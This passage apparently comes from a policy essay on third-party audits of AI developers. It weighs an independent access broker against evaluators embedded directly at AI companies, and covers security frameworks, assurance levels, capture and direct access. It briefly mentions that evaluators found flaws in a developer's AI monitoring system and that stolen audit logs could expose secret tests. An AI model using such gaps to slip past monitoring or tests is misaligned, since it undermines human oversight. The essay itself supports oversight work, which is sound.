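The framework from Hurel and colleagues is the most detailed published account of how to secure an evaluator's access. It matches types of access with risks such as theft, tampering and accidental exposure, and lists controls for each. It rates the ability to alter a model as the riskiest kind of access, which would help a broker decide, for example, to limit permission to change a model's weights more tightly than permission to read activations.

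The framework is less useful for deciding who should be in charge. Its table of controls assigns every technical measure to the developer and most of the procedural and contractual ones to the developer and evaluator jointly, with no role for an independent broker. The framework also excludes access by regulators and law enforcement, and concentrates on threats to the developer's model. A broker that adopted it would have to add protections for the auditor, including secret tests, a tamper-proof log and a right to publish.

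### How much assurance would a broker add?

Brundage and colleagues rate audits on four AI Assurance Levels, according to how confident readers can be in the conclusions. (The similarly named AL1 to AL3 describe only how much access an evaluator gets.) Level 1 matches the best practice of early 2026, when auditors relied heavily on information from the company. At level 2, auditors see more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and consider the company as a whole. At level 4, they could rule out significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues considered levels 3 and 4 infeasible in January 2026 and recommended level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers.

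The hypothetical audit above would fall between levels 1 and 2. The hashes would confirm that the auditors had examined the right checkpoints, and the random sample would stop the developer from choosing the examples that made it look best. But it would cover only one stage of training and include no interviews. It would also be far short of level 4, because the broker could not tell whether the developer had left some scoring rules out of the files.

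A broker could also help keep reports up to date. Brundage and colleagues want findings to lapse automatically when the assumptions behind them stop being true. If developers had to register the hash of each model they released, the broker could mark an audit as out of date as soon as the model changed.

### Capture, delay and a single point of failure

A broker could recreate the problems it was meant to solve, because developers would deal with it constantly, know its rules best and be the most obvious next employers for its staff. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could do more to protect AI companies than people. A broker that approved only safe, familiar requests would do this while still producing an impressive number of completed audits. If the broker published how many requests it refused or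 narrowed, and why, the problem would be easier to notice.

A broker could also be slow. Regulators approved no applications for non-public data in the first 10 months of Article 40's vetted-access route, even though the law favored the researchers. Staff at a new broker would have similar reasons for caution, because a leak could end their careers while a late audit probably wouldn't. Fixed deadlines would help only if missing them had consequences.

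Finally, a single broker would be an attractive target for attackers. Even if it held no model weights, anyone who stole its logs could learn which models auditors suspected and which secret tests they used. A long outage could also stop every audit in progress. India licenses several aggregators to avoid relying on one company, but there are too few AI audits to support many brokers. Brokers that competed for developers' business might also do so by being lenient. It would be more practical for one public body to set the rules and assign auditors, and for several secure sites to run the tests and store the logs.

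### The case for direct access

The strongest objection to a broker is that good investigators often don't know what to ask for. To request artefacts, they have to list the evidence in advance, but an engineer's remark can lead an evaluator inside the company to a document she didn't know existed. METR found flaws in Anthropic's monitoring system and read the company's private estimate of how much AI was speeding up its work, and an auditor restricted to activations and training samples would have seen neither.

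The AI Evaluator Forum's letter calls for giving embedded evaluators the same access to relevant systems, data and offices as senior employees who do comparable work, and for letting them speak candidly with staff one to one. It also calls for limiting redactions to a few categories and a fixed period. A broker that had to approve each document and conversation would make these conditions harder to meet.

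Direct access has also become more realistic. In 2025, Tlaie and Farrell called on-site evaluation the preferred format but "currently unfeasible". A year later, Anthropic and OpenAI had evaluators in their offices. Where a developer will give evaluators that much freedom, a broker would add delay and another organisation that could leak information.

But Anthropic and OpenAI chose their own evaluators, and Apollo is already complaining that OpenAI narrowed its assignment. An outside body could assign the evaluators, keep their records and rule on disputes without approving each request. The consent artefact would then be most useful for repeated technical tests and for qualified auditors that no developer has invited.
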